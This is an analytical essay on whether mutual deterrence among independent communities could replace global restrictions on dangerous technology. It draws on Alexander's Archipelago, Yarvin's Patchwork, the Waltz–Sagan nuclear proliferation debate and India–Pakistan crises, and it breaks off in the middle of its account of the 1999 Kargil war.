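# Mutual deterrence among communities as a substitute for global restrictions on dangerous technology

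## The choice between a common enforcer and mutual threats

Under mutual deterrence, armed parties refrain from attacking one another because each expects the others to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it during the Cold War, and political scientists still argue about whether it would work among more states. Kenneth Waltz thought that the spread of nuclear weapons to more states could make war rarer, while Scott Sagan thought that it would bring accidents and misjudgements. The same question arises for any technology with which one group could ruin all the others. Suppose that the world consists of many self-governing communities, ranging in size from settlements to states, that recognise no superior. They could submit to a global restriction that forbids every community to develop or hold the technology and is backed by inspectors and an enforcer. Or they could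 let one another arm and rely on mutual threats to keep the peace.

Many writers have expected weapons to lead to a single world power. Palladium's *The Orbital Authority* (2025) traces that expectation from Rudyard Kipling's airships through H. G. Wells's air power to the nuclear missile. It then questions whether anyone should want this result, given how much of human development came out of Greek city-states, Renaissance Italy and divided premodern Europe. The historical argument is loose, because the states in those places also fought one another often, with weapons that could not destroy a continent. But it explains why people keep looking for an order without a world government, and two blog writers have worked out rival versions in some detail.

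### Archipelago and Patchwork

In Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals an unmapped chain of islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians start one community and lesbian separatists start another, and each writes its own charter. The wizard then forbids the communities to make war on each other and sets up a common government, UniGov. Every community pays towards one army, whose task is to crush anyone who invades a neighbour.

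UniGov also stops harms that cross borders without an invasion. In Alexander's example, if some communities heat the climate with carbon emissions and refuse to stop, UniGov sends the same army. It also keeps communities from broadcasting unwanted media at each other, teaches every child about the alternatives, and guarantees free passage out to anyone who wants to leave. Alexander therefore gives UniGov much more to do than guard the right of exit, the only role that *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 essay, attributes to it. He lists no rule on weapons research, but on any natural reading the rule on cross-border harm would cover a community building something able to wipe out its neighbours.

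An earlier form of the idea addressed technology directly. In another version of the essay, Alexander recalls an online world-building game in which some players wanted knights on horseback and others wanted mile-long starships, and nobody could explain why the starship owners had not conquered the knights. His solution was a world government that confined each homeland to the level of technology its founders had picked and kept every other group out. He needed magic to enforce this arrangement, which comes close to a global restriction.

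The reasoning behind UniGov is that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. When everyone fights, even the winners end up worse off than they would have been in peace, so people gain from a ruler who can crush whoever starts a fight. Alexander concedes that a ruler strong enough to end war could also become a tyrant.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar order four decades earlier, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He defended a minimal state, one that protects people against force and does little else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, he hoped that such a state could serve as a framework for many communities. The communities need not be libertarian. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) gives the example of a commune or kibbutz next door to a community with private property. *Has Nozick Failed to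 Give Us Utopia?* describes the state's two functions in this framework as stopping communities from attacking one another and protecting the individual's right to leave. Alexander says that he reached his version without knowing of Nozick's, so Nozick was probably not his source.

Even an enforcer this small has critics. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas denies Nozick's claim that the framework and the minimal state are the same thing. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) goes further and argues that Nozick's case for any state fails at every step. Someone who accepts that conclusion has a strong reason to hope that communities can manage without an enforcer.

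Curtis Yarvin thinks communities can do without a common enforcer. He wrote as Mencius Moldbug on a blog he began in 2007 to build a new ideology, according to Eurozine's *A theorist of American authoritarianism*. In *Patchwork*, Yarvin (2008) proposed replacing existing governments with tens or even hundreds of thousands of independent mini-countries, with no UniGov above them. A joint-stock company would own and rule each one, and residents who disliked its rule could leave but could not vote. He calls the territory a patch and the company a realm. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, a much later essay, Alexander accuses Yarvin of dropping his early ideas once they came near power. The design is still useful to study because Yarvin states most of its assumptions openly.

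*Patchwork, A Reader*, Cave Complex's reprint of the whole series, has only a few pages on how realms keep from attacking each other. Yarvin rejects a central authority because any body with the power to judge and enforce is itself the government. Realms would have conventions on shared resources such as the atmosphere, the oceans and orbital space, and delegates would meet occasionally to update them. If a majority of realms imposed a carbon scheme that the minority thought absurd, he would have the minority go along with it, but he provides no one to enforce this.

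Yarvin's plan for security depends on how each realm is ruled. He calls a realm "orderly" when competent managers run it under unified control and solely for financial return, and he writes that orderly realms are ones "for whom deterrence always works". If one of them considers preying on a neighbour, the disapproval of other realms should deter it, since that disapproval could spread to its own residents and cost it money. If disapproval fails, the neighbours retaliate by force. He expects this to work because war is seldom profitable and victims can easily make it less so. Over time, he expects both sides of every border to cut their armaments to the level that can inflict enough pain to deter an attack. If all realms were orderly, their armies would shrink into police forces.

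Yarvin acknowledges some of the weak points. He says that irrational rulers may attack for any reason or none, and that threats will not necessarily stop them. He proposes temporary alliances against such rulers, and assumes that every realm would contribute its share of the defence because shirking would damage its reputation too badly. He concedes that orders with many centres of power have a poor record of stability, and that such an order can merge into one state, fall under a dominant member or split into two warring camps. He offers little historical evidence for deterrence between realms, and admits that history provides no supply of rational sovereigns, so the idea remains untested.

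He also does not discuss anonymous attacks in that passage. By his own definition, an orderly realm will prey on others whenever doing so is more profitable than cooperating. His picture of two sides facing each other across a border assumes that the victim knows who attacked. A profit-seeking realm that could ruin a competitor without anyone finding out would have no financial reason to refrain.

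Small communities may also lack the means to threaten anyone. The Elysian, an online magazine, argues that "network states", proposed countries that begin as online communities, would have to build powerful militaries or rely on any remaining large states for protection. Relying on a large state would again give them a protector with its own interests, but without a charter like UniGov's.

### How a threat prevents an attack

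*Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that he is better off not taking some action. Often no one has to state a threat. According to an essay published by the Arms Control Association, governments rule out whole categories of action because of how others might respond, and eventually forget that anyone ever proposed them. Successful deterrence is therefore hard to observe, because an attack that a threat prevented looks the same from outside as an attack that no one wanted.

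The calculation itself is short. Let G be the gain that a would-be attacker expects. Let a be the chance that others identify the attacker, r the chance that they retaliate once they have done so, and D the damage that retaliation does. A rational attacker holds back when

a × r × D > G

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and suffer damage of 100 from retaliation, and an identified attacker faces a 90% chance of retaliation. If identification is certain, the attacker's expected damage is 1 × 0.9 × 100 = 90, which outweighs the gain and deters the attack. If the chance of identification is only 10%, the expected damage is 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9, which is less than the gain, so deterrence fails even though both sides' weapons and the victim's resolve are unchanged. With these numbers, the break-even chance of identification is about 11%.

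The victim might try to make up for poor detection by threatening greater damage. At a 10% chance of identification, the damage D would have to exceed about 111, and at 1%, about 1,111. But retaliation cannot destroy more than the attacker has. Very large threats are also hard to believe, and if the attacker doubts them, r falls as D rises.

Mistaken blame weakens deterrence further. Suppose a community has a chance w of suffering retaliation for an attack it did not make. It then faces an expected loss even if it stays peaceful, so it is deterred only by the extra loss it expects from attacking, (a − w) × r × D. If the chance of correct identification is 15% and there are no mistakes, the expected loss from attacking is 13.5 and the threat works. Adding a 5% chance that the community is blamed for another's attack reduces the difference to 9, and the threat fails. Victims who retaliate against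 the first plausible suspect therefore weaken their own deterrent as well as punishing the innocent.

All of these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a retaliatory force deters only attackers who know about it, and an attacker who wrongly thinks he can hide will act as if he can. The model also leaves out pride, panic and disputes within governments. It is still useful as a minimum test, because if a threat would not deter a calm, well-informed attacker in the model, there is little reason to expect it to deter a frightened one.

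### Six conditions

The inequality depends on six conditions, and a case for mutual deterrence over a particular technology has to meet all of them.

1. The harm is a choice. The sum describes a decision, and nobody performs it before an accident. Fear of retaliation may lead people to spend more on safety, since carelessness is partly a choice too, but it cannot stop the error that happens in spite of their care.

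2. Others can identify the chooser, well enough to justify a response and to aim it. This is attribution, the term a in the inequality. A column of tanks identifies itself. For harms that appear long after the act, or far away from it, the chance of identification may sit well below the break-even point.

3. The chooser has something to lose. If retaliation can destroy only 5 units of value because the attacker owns no more than that, the expected cost is 4.5 even when identification is certain, and a gain of 10 outweighs it. Yarvin's realms meet this condition by design, since a realm's capital is its land and the land cannot run away. Others do not: Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence* calls the great difficulty of deterring deeply motivated terrorists an unchanging feature of the problem, and sees more promise in deterring the people who help them.

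4. Retaliation survives the attack. Strategists speak of a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can absorb an attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Where a surprise attack would cut the chance of retaliation from 90% to 5%, the expected cost falls from 90 to 5 and striking first becomes attractive. The victim can work this out as well, and so has a reason to strike even earlier.

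5. Each holder controls its own weapon. A community may do the sum correctly, decide for peace and then find that a mutinous officer, a thief or a faulty machine has launched the attack anyway. Yarvin has an answer to mutiny. The shareholders of a realm hold pieces of a cryptographic key, and the realm's weapons will not fire without an authorisation that leads back to it. He designed the locks to protect owners from their own employees, but neighbours would benefit from them too. The more holders there are, the more places there are in which such a lock can fail.

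6. The harm leaves someone able to respond. A victim's forces may perish and its allies may still retaliate on its behalf. Nobody can do so after a harm that kills or subdues everyone. Occasional failure also counts for far more here. A threat that prevents disaster with 99% reliability in each year will still fail at least once in a century with a probability of about 63%, which people can live with if the disaster is a border war and cannot if it is the last one.

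Among these conditions, identification, stakes and surviving forces come in degrees, and strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. If retaliation is certain and devastating, for example, a moderate chance of detection may be enough. But increasing the threat does not help when nobody chose the harm, when a weapon has slipped out of its holder's control, or when there is nobody to carry out the threat.

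An enforcer that only punishes must meet much the same conditions as mutual threats. UniGov's army cannot punish an attacker that UniGov has failed to identify, and the threat of punishment will not deter a community with nothing to lose. The army has one advantage over Patchwork's neighbours: its forces can be based outside the victim's territory, so most of them would survive an attack on one community. A common enforcer's larger advantages come from what it can do before an attack.

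### Stopping an attack from working, and stopping a weapon from existing

Everything so far concerns deterrence by punishment, which threatens an adversary with a loss greater than his gain. From here on, "deterrence" on its own means this kind. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* also describes deterrence by denial, in which the adversary holds back because he expects his efforts to fail. Walls, shelters and missile defences work this way.

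Denial lowers the other side of the inequality, the attacker's expected gain. If an attack that would bring 10 succeeds only half the time, the expected gain is 5, and the weak threat from the earlier example, with its expected loss of 9, is sufficient. Denial can also work without any threat. If the attack costs 1 unit to prepare, an attacker whose chance of success is below 10% loses on average by trying. The defender does not need to know who the attacker is or what he owns, and a good shelter also protects against accidents. But for some weapons no adequate defence exists, or the defence costs many times as much as the attack. Communities without a common government can use denial too, so a case where denial succeeded does not show that mutual threats would have been enough.

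A threat can deter a rival from using a weapon or from acquiring it. In Patchwork, realms may arm, and their neighbours threaten to respond if they use their weapons aggressively. A global restriction is meant to prevent acquisition itself. Without a common enforcer, communities that want to prevent acquisition have to threaten a preventive strike, an attack meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability.

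Washington Examiner's *Deterrence and Prevention* lays out the two positions in the argument over going to war with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. Supporters of deterrence saw no need to attack him if others could deter him from using weapons of mass destruction, while supporters of prevention thought action was necessary because no one could be confident that deterrence would work. Both sides regarded the step from deterrence to prevention as a radical break, and supporters of deterrence added that it meant starting a war without the excuse of necessity.

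Acquiring a weapon is usually harder to deter than using it, and the inequality helps explain why. A weapon is valuable to a community even if it is never fired, because it protects the community and makes others listen to it. Suppose this value is 40, while an attack would gain 10. Others may hesitate to start a war over a laboratory that has hurt no one, so suppose the chance of a strike is 30% if the community builds the weapon and 90% if it attacks. Even if detection is certain and a strike does damage of 100, the expected damage from building is only 30, so the community builds. The expected damage from using the weapon is 90, against a gain of 10, so the same neighbours can easily deter an attack. The figures are only illustrative, but a rational government can be easy to deter from attacking even when it cannot be deterred from arming.

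Detection is rarely certain at this stage either. Watchers have to recognise a weapon from research that may have peaceful uses, and early enough for a strike to make a difference. Inspectors with a right of entry can find out more than spies can, which is a large part of the case for a common enforcer. How much power that enforcer needs is a separate question. *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* accepts that nuclear weapons, and perhaps AI research, call for a global agency. It argues that the agency should do nothing else precisely because it is needed, since an inspectorate that also pushed its members to change their domestic laws would soon lose the credibility it relies on to gain entry.

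## Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have been the longest test of mutual deterrence, and the best-known argument about extending it to more states began with a short paper, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Waltz, 1981). Waltz counted seven states, including India and Israel, that had acquired nuclear weapons in 35 years. He expected there to be ten, twelve or eighteen one day, and thought the world would probably be safer as a result. Most people at the time thought each new nuclear state made nuclear war more likely. Waltz found it odd that writers expected new nuclear states to use the weapons on one another when the existing ones never had.

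Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied to Waltz in a 1994 article. The two men published revised versions of both pieces, with rebuttals, as a book in 1995. In his chapter, *More Will Be Worse*, Sagan disputes almost every step of Waltz's argument. In his curriculum vitae, Sagan (2026) lists a 2012 third edition of the book with new sections on Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

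### Waltz's argument, step by step

Waltz starts from anarchy, which in political science means the absence of any authority above states. Yarvin's realms would also exist in anarchy. A state in anarchy must ensure its own survival, so the chance of peace depends on what states must do to feel safe. Before 1914 the German army believed it could escape a two-front war only by defeating France first, so it sought security by planning an attack. A weapon that protects its owner without the need to seize territory removes this motive to attack.

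Waltz argues that nuclear weapons make it hard for leaders to misjudge what a war could cost them. Many wars have begun with such misjudgements. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854 on scant information because they expected an easy victory, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 although its plan needed a run of unlikely events to succeed. A leader comparing conventional armies has to guess at the resolve of allies and the course of campaigns, while a leader facing nuclear missiles needs to know only that some would get through. Whether he would lose two cities or ten hardly affects his decision. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev moved with great care because they had little to gain and could lose everything.

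In the inequality given earlier, this means the damage D is so large that even a tiny chance of retaliation r is enough to deter. If an attacker stands to gain 10 and lose 10,000, and everyone knows who he is, any chance of retaliation above 0.1% deters him. Waltz therefore argues that uncertainty about the response is enough to stop an attacker, which is his answer to an old puzzle about credibility. A country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, and may bring more warheads down on itself, so a ruthless attacker might expect no reply. But if he guessed wrong, he could lose his own country.

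People also tend to care more about keeping their own territory than others care about taking it, which gives an attacker another reason to expect retaliation. This argument applies only where ownership is clear. Waltz concedes that nuclear threats do not protect disputed land, and gives the territories occupied by Israel as an example.

His third step is that small forces suffice. A deterrent force has to meet three requirements:

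- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to set off the weapons by accident or without authority.

Waltz thinks that even poor states can manage this, because warheads are small, light and easy to hide. A minor nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let others infer a larger number. An attacker would have to be certain where every real one was. Waltz recalls that in 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee 100%. He applies the same reasoning to China in the 1970s, which had an estimated 60 to 80 medium-range missiles, 60 to 80 intermediate-range missiles and 80 obsolete bombers. Much of this force might have failed, but Soviet leaders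 could not be sure that all of it would.

From these steps Waltz concludes that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is "more to be welcomed than feared". He specifies gradual spread because he thinks rapid change could be destabilising and new owners need time to learn the limits the weapons place on them. He wants the United States to judge each case separately and to stop trying so hard to keep every new country from getting the weapons, though he does not want it to hand them out.

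### His answers to the usual fears

Waltz argues that deterrence needs rulers who dislike catastrophic risks, even if they calculate badly. He thinks nearly all rulers dislike such risks. His examples are Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, who were then the standard examples of mad dictators. Amin slaughtered people at home but stopped goading Britain once it seemed that British troops might come. Libya and Egypt exchanged air raids in July 1977, but both sides kept the fighting under control.

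Adolf Hitler is a harder case for Waltz's argument. Waltz believes that the prospect of massive destruction in Germany would almost surely have deterred Hitler in the 1930s, but he accepts that the Hitler of 1945 would have fired nuclear weapons if he had had them. He answers that no one would push a nuclear state to total defeat. But an aggressor with nuclear weapons might then keep his regime and some of his conquests. Waltz later accepted something close to this. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the book's second edition, quotes his view that if Iraq had seemed to have a few bombs in 1990, the United States might have answered the invasion of Kuwait with only an embargo.

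Waltz expects few unstable governments to start a nuclear programme, because it takes years of patient administration and soldiers who want power at home prefer troops and squadrons. If a state that already had nuclear weapons fell into civil war, he cannot see whom the factions would target. If one did fire a warhead at a rival's stronghold, he thinks the tragedy would be national rather than international.

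Waltz also expects arms races to fade. Armies meant to fight each other have to match each other's strength, but a force meant to retaliate needs only to survive an attack and do enough damage afterward to deter one. If a rival builds another thousand missiles and still cannot destroy that force, the state that holds it does not need to build more.

Waltz also discusses anonymous attack, but more briefly. He imagines a radical state exploding a warhead in an Israeli city to block a peace settlement, and replies that its leaders could not be sure of remaining unidentified. He also sees a benefit in the risk of mistaken blame. A nuclear Libya would have to watch its rhetoric, because the victim of someone else's anonymous attack might use it as an opportunity to strike Libya. This second point is weaker than he supposes. Fear of being blamed for someone else's bomb is a reason to speak softly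 or not to own bombs, but it does not discourage an owner from using one, since mistaken blame weakens deterrence.

### Sagan's reply: armies hold the weapons

Sagan agrees that new nuclear states have a strong interest in avoiding nuclear war. He doubts that they will reliably act on it, because large organisations, mostly military ones, build, guard and operate the weapons. He draws on organisation theory, the study of how bodies such as firms, hospitals and armies actually make decisions. Even when the people in them are intelligent and sane, such organisations run on routines, often take the first acceptable option instead of looking for the best, and pursue a measurable target until they lose sight of its purpose. Their branches also compete for money and independence.

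Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, points out that optimists such as Waltz and pessimists such as Sagan largely agree on what stable deterrence requires. Nobody must launch a preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, both sides must have forces that can survive a first strike, and nobody must fire a weapon by accident or without authority. Sagan first tests his theory on the United States, which he treats as a hard case. If a professional military under firm civilian control had trouble meeting these requirements, he expects states where generals govern or where governments choose officers for loyalty to do worse.

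#### The temptation to strike first

Waltz gives two reasons why preventive strikes should be rare. A strike early in a rival's programme is safe but achieves little, since the victim can rebuild. Once the rival may have even a few bombs, a strike risks retaliation. He thought Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981 had only hardened Arab determination to get the weapons.

Sagan replies that officers are more inclined than civilians to expect war in the long run, so fighting now looks better to them than fighting later. They are also trained to define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and they leave the aftermath to politicians. He finds this reasoning throughout the early Cold War. In September 1950 President Harry Truman dismissed the head of the Air War College, Major General Orvil Anderson, for advocating preventive nuclear war to the press, but others kept recommending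 it in private. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned his fellow chiefs that the United States would soon have entrusted its survival to "a small group of proven barbarians". In November 1954 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that the chiefs could guarantee a good outcome in a nuclear war only before the Soviet Union had plenty of atomic weapons.

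President Dwight Eisenhower turned the idea down, though he apparently had no moral objections to it. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left the whole area from the Elbe to Vladivostok starving and without a government.

Sagan does not claim that the United States nearly attacked, but his evidence weakens Waltz's argument because these officers recommended war even after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A small and uncertain threat of retaliation did not deter everyone who understood it. Civilian leaders refused each time, and they refused again in the early 1960s, when American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear sites and asked Moscow to join in or at least acquiesce. Moscow would not cooperate, and fear of Soviet retaliation helped to end the plan. The American record therefore fits Waltz's prediction for civilian leaders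 and Sagan's for military officers, so much depends on which group makes the final decision in a new nuclear state.

#### Forces that routine gave away

Waltz assumes that no state will tolerate a vulnerable deterrent. Sagan answers that an air force may prefer more aircraft to better shelters. He notes that the US Navy's leaders did not want missile submarines and that a committee of outsiders had to push the project forward. Those submarines became the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal. China tested its first bomb in 1964 but did not have a second-strike capability it could rely on until the early 1980s.

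Routine practices can also make a well-protected nuclear force vulnerable. Missile submarines are usually the hardest part of an arsenal to find. In the early 1970s, the Soviet navy sent orders to its Pacific submarines through a cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. It left many messages unencrypted because it thought those waters were safe from spies, and it put up a sign on the beach warning fishermen not to anchor near the cable. The crew of the American submarine *Halibut* found the cable easily and tapped it. The US Navy then knew when and where the missile submarines would patrol, and could keep an attack submarine behind each of them. Soviet commanders believed their deterrent was secure until a spy told them it was not.

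Sagan's other case involves conventional aircraft. In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many bombers and fighters as Israel, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser called this force a deterrent. During the crisis the Egyptian air force parked most of its planes wingtip to wingtip so that they could launch quickly. It sent up patrols each day at dawn, when it thought an attack most likely, and brought them down at 7:30. The Israelis had watched this routine and struck at 7:45, while the planes were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast. They destroyed almost the whole force within hours.

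These cases are convincing evidence that a government can have a vulnerable deterrent without knowing it, but less convincing evidence that others would exploit the weakness when nuclear weapons are involved. Israel did not need to destroy every Egyptian bomber, because a few survivors could have done it only limited harm. The United States never attacked the submarines it was trailing, and nobody attacked China in the sixteen or more years before its force was secure.

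#### Accidents and false alarms

Sagan's argument about accidents draws on *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems whose parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily follow, and where events move too fast for anyone to step in. Large nuclear arsenals have both features. Adding safety devices can even make accidents more likely, because each device is one more part that can interact with the rest.

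At the radar base at Thule in Greenland, a backup check on the warning system could have helped cause a false warning of attack. In the late 1950s the United States built a chain of radars to detect a Soviet missile attack, and planned to launch its bombers on that warning. If the link to Thule went dead, nobody would know whether a bomb had destroyed the base or the line had failed. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) therefore installed sensors there to detect a nuclear explosion. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, wanted its own check and kept a B-52 circling over the base. The plane carried thermonuclear bombs because it was part of a force on airborne alert. No one at headquarters imagined that it might crash and its bombs explode. That could have cut the radar link, set off the sensors and silenced the plane, and each of these signals would have seemed to confirm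 an attack. Civilian leaders ended the airborne alert in 1968 after several B-52 crashes, but the command still planned to send armed bombers over Thule in future crises.

Three more incidents happened during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles. It then fired the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled, without considering how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so that they could launch them independently, and someone later altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities. On 28 October, NORAD received word that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. The staff discovered only after no explosion came that a radar operator had put in a test tape simulating an attack.

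Of these, the Malmstrom case most damages Waltz's argument, since it meant that a few officers could have started a nuclear war on their own. The Tampa alarm can support either man's argument. The system produced a false warning at the worst possible time, but the United States did not fire, and it could wait because one warhead on Florida would not have disarmed it. A country with ten missiles and a hostile neighbour might feel that it could not wait.

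Sagan expects new nuclear states to face greater danger. Many share a border with their rivals and would have only minutes to judge a warning. Some build in secret, so no outsider checks their safety work. UN inspectors found an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that one of them thought a fall from a desk might set the bomb off. Leaders who fear being killed suddenly may also let subordinates decide whether to launch. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised officers to launch missiles carrying 25 biological and 50 chemical warheads if they believed that a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. On 28 January, during the war, American bombers blew up an ammunition store near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had been nuclear.

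### What Waltz and Sagan made of the same record

Waltz argues that fear teaches people to be careful. Every nuclear country has kept control of its weapons, even when they were crude and its relations with its enemies were at their worst. A country can't have nuclear weapons without skilled technicians, and new owners know that a stray warhead could bring retaliation. No accident has led to a nuclear war. Waltz also doubts that officers are more warlike than civilians, because soldiers dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would look like.

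Sagan disputes the claim about learning. The procedures behind the incidents of 1962 did not change, and American commanders repeated many of the same risky operations during a nuclear alert in October 1973. He attributes this to how organisations assign blame. Dismissing an operator costs less than redesigning a system, and operators who know this keep quiet about mistakes. A president's fear of nuclear war therefore does not guarantee that his subordinates will be careful, and an officer who could warn him of a danger may stay silent to protect his own career.

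Waltz thought that small nuclear forces were enough for deterrence, and blamed the huge American and Soviet arsenals on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replies that if muddled thinking can lead a state to build far too many weapons, it could also lead one to build a force that fails. Waltz's broader theory of international politics allows for states that behave foolishly, since competition eventually eliminates them. Sagan points out that when states have nuclear weapons, this might happen through a nuclear war.

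The two debated again in 2010, in an exchange about abolishing nuclear weapons. Merry, in *A TNI Classic*, quotes Waltz's claim that the weapons had "caused sixty-five years of peace". Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, raised the 1999 war between India and Pakistan, whose rivalry both camps treat as a test, and complained that Waltz had ignored terrorism. In the second edition of their book, he had already argued that terrorists with a stolen bomb would leave "no return address" and need not fear retaliation. Waltz, in *Waltz Responds*, called terrorists a big annoyance who cannot hold territory or tear a society apart. His reply addresses how much harm terrorists can do without explaining how anyone would deter them, and it would not be reassuring if a small group could do unlimited harm.

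The National Interest raises an objection that applies even if every organisation works perfectly. It faults Waltz and Sagan for treating war as something that an attacker starts and a threat prevents. War can also start when each side hopes the other will back down, as Britain and Germany did over Poland in 1939. When nuclear states quarrel, each knows that the other is afraid and may try to exploit that fear, so a dispute becomes what the economist Thomas Schelling called a contest in risk-taking. A government that believed Waltz's theory could press its demands, confident that its rival would yield, and two such governments might both refuse to back down.

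The review supports this with examples from the Cold War. Soviet policy hardened soon after the first Soviet bomb, whereas Waltz would have expected caution. In 1962 American leaders accepted a confrontation over Cuba that Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought could well lead to general war. The objection also applies to Yarvin's realms, which would have borders and shared resources to quarrel over.

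Later work addresses much the same questions. Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022) has chapters on preventive war, the survival of nuclear forces, command and control in regional nuclear powers, and the limits of nuclear learning.

### What decades without a nuclear war can show

In Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), the analyst Michael Krepon calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz has to be right every time. A little arithmetic shows how much the peaceful record helps Waltz. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, and in the 77 years to 2026 no two nuclear states fought a nuclear war. Suppose that the risk of such a war had been the same in every year:

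| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without a nuclear war | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The 77 years without nuclear war are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% or more, which would have made such a run very unlikely. They do much less to separate a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 93% at the lower risk and 46% at the higher, so someone who began by finding the two equally likely should now favour the lower by about two to one. That doesn't settle which is right, and over the next century the lower risk implies a 10% chance of nuclear war while the higher implies 63%.

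A constant yearly risk is a simplification, because the danger is concentrated in crises such as that of 1962. Most of the record also comes from a few rivalries, so it is weaker evidence about new pairs of enemies. Near misses therefore matter a great deal to Sagan, who likens the Cold War to two states crossing thin ice, because they provide evidence about the risk before a disaster happens. But people can still disagree about whether safeguards or luck prevented disaster in each case, and Knopf concludes that the historical record alone is unlikely to settle the argument.

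Knopf also warns against choosing a policy simply because the theory behind it is right more often. If Waltz's predictions held for nine rivalries and failed in a tenth, a scholar might count that as a success, even though the one failure could be disastrous for the people of the two countries involved.

### What the argument owes to nuclear weapons in particular

Waltz never claimed that his reasoning worked for every dangerous technology, and several of its steps depend on facts about nuclear weapons.

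Waltz assumes that the victim will know where to aim. A missile or bomber usually reveals where it came from, and Waltz says an invader supplies both the reason to retaliate and the target. But he also argues that small states can easily deliver a bomb, because a truck could drive it in from a neighbouring country. Such methods make a small force hard to destroy, but they would also hide who owned it. Deterring a truck bomb therefore depends on there being few possible culprits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an investigation can begin with a short list. If thousands of groups could make a weapon, the victim would have too many suspects to threaten them all.

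The list is short partly because the weapons are hard to make. Waltz thinks that a small nuclear force can be cheaper than a conventional arms race, but building one still takes a long time and teams of specialists. He counts on this difficulty to stop the least stable governments from building one, and a slow programme also gives neighbours time to notice and adapt. If a small team could make a comparable weapon in a few months, the difficulty would no longer stop those governments, and the weapons could spread much faster than the gradual pace he welcomed.

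Nuclear weapons also do most of their damage where someone aims them. A government can fire one warhead at a military base and hold back the rest, and Waltz expects a few such shots to sober everyone and end the fighting quickly. But he admits that fallout from an all-out war between the superpowers would kill millions outside their borders. Limited use would be impossible with an agent that copied itself after release, because its owner could not choose the victims or stop it when the other side gave way.

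Waltz's optimism about letting weak states acquire nuclear weapons also depends on his view that a failure of deterrence between them would do limited damage. He wrote in 1981 that two superpowers dominated the world and would have every reason to stay out of a nuclear war between smaller states. He allowed that a weak state might one day use its weapons and destroy itself along with a neighbour, but wrote, "If such states use nuclear weapons, the world will not end".

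## India and Pakistan as the test both sides accept

India and Pakistan had already fought three wars when each tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They share a border, and both claim Kashmir, which is divided by a military boundary called the Line of Control. Pakistan's generals can overrule its elected leaders, the kind of arrangement that worried Sagan. In the second edition of his book with Sagan, according to The National Interest, Waltz wrote that "only limited wars can be fought" between nuclear states, because invading a nuclear enemy's homeland would be too risky. Sagan expected deterrence in South Asia to fail one day and a war there to turn nuclear.

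Two recent accounts cover the crises since then. Sood (2026), in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, gives the view of a former Indian diplomat. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, give a Pakistani view. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022. Both accounts describe leaders who handled nuclear weapons more carefully than foreign commentators believed. Former officials have an interest in saying so, but the agreement between the two sides is still some evidence that it is true.

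India and Pakistan each have roughly 160 to 180 nuclear warheads, but for different purposes. India has promised not to use them first, though it reserves the right to use them in response to a chemical or biological attack. Pakistan has made no such promise because it wants its weapons to offset India's stronger conventional forces.

### Kargil, 1999

In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil and occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet. From there they could threaten the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan's government called the intruders Kashmiri militants, but Indian intelligence intercepted phone calls showing that the army had planned the operation. India attacked uphill and sent in its air force, with orders not to cross the Line. The fighting had killed more than a thousand people by the time India cleared the heights in late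 July.

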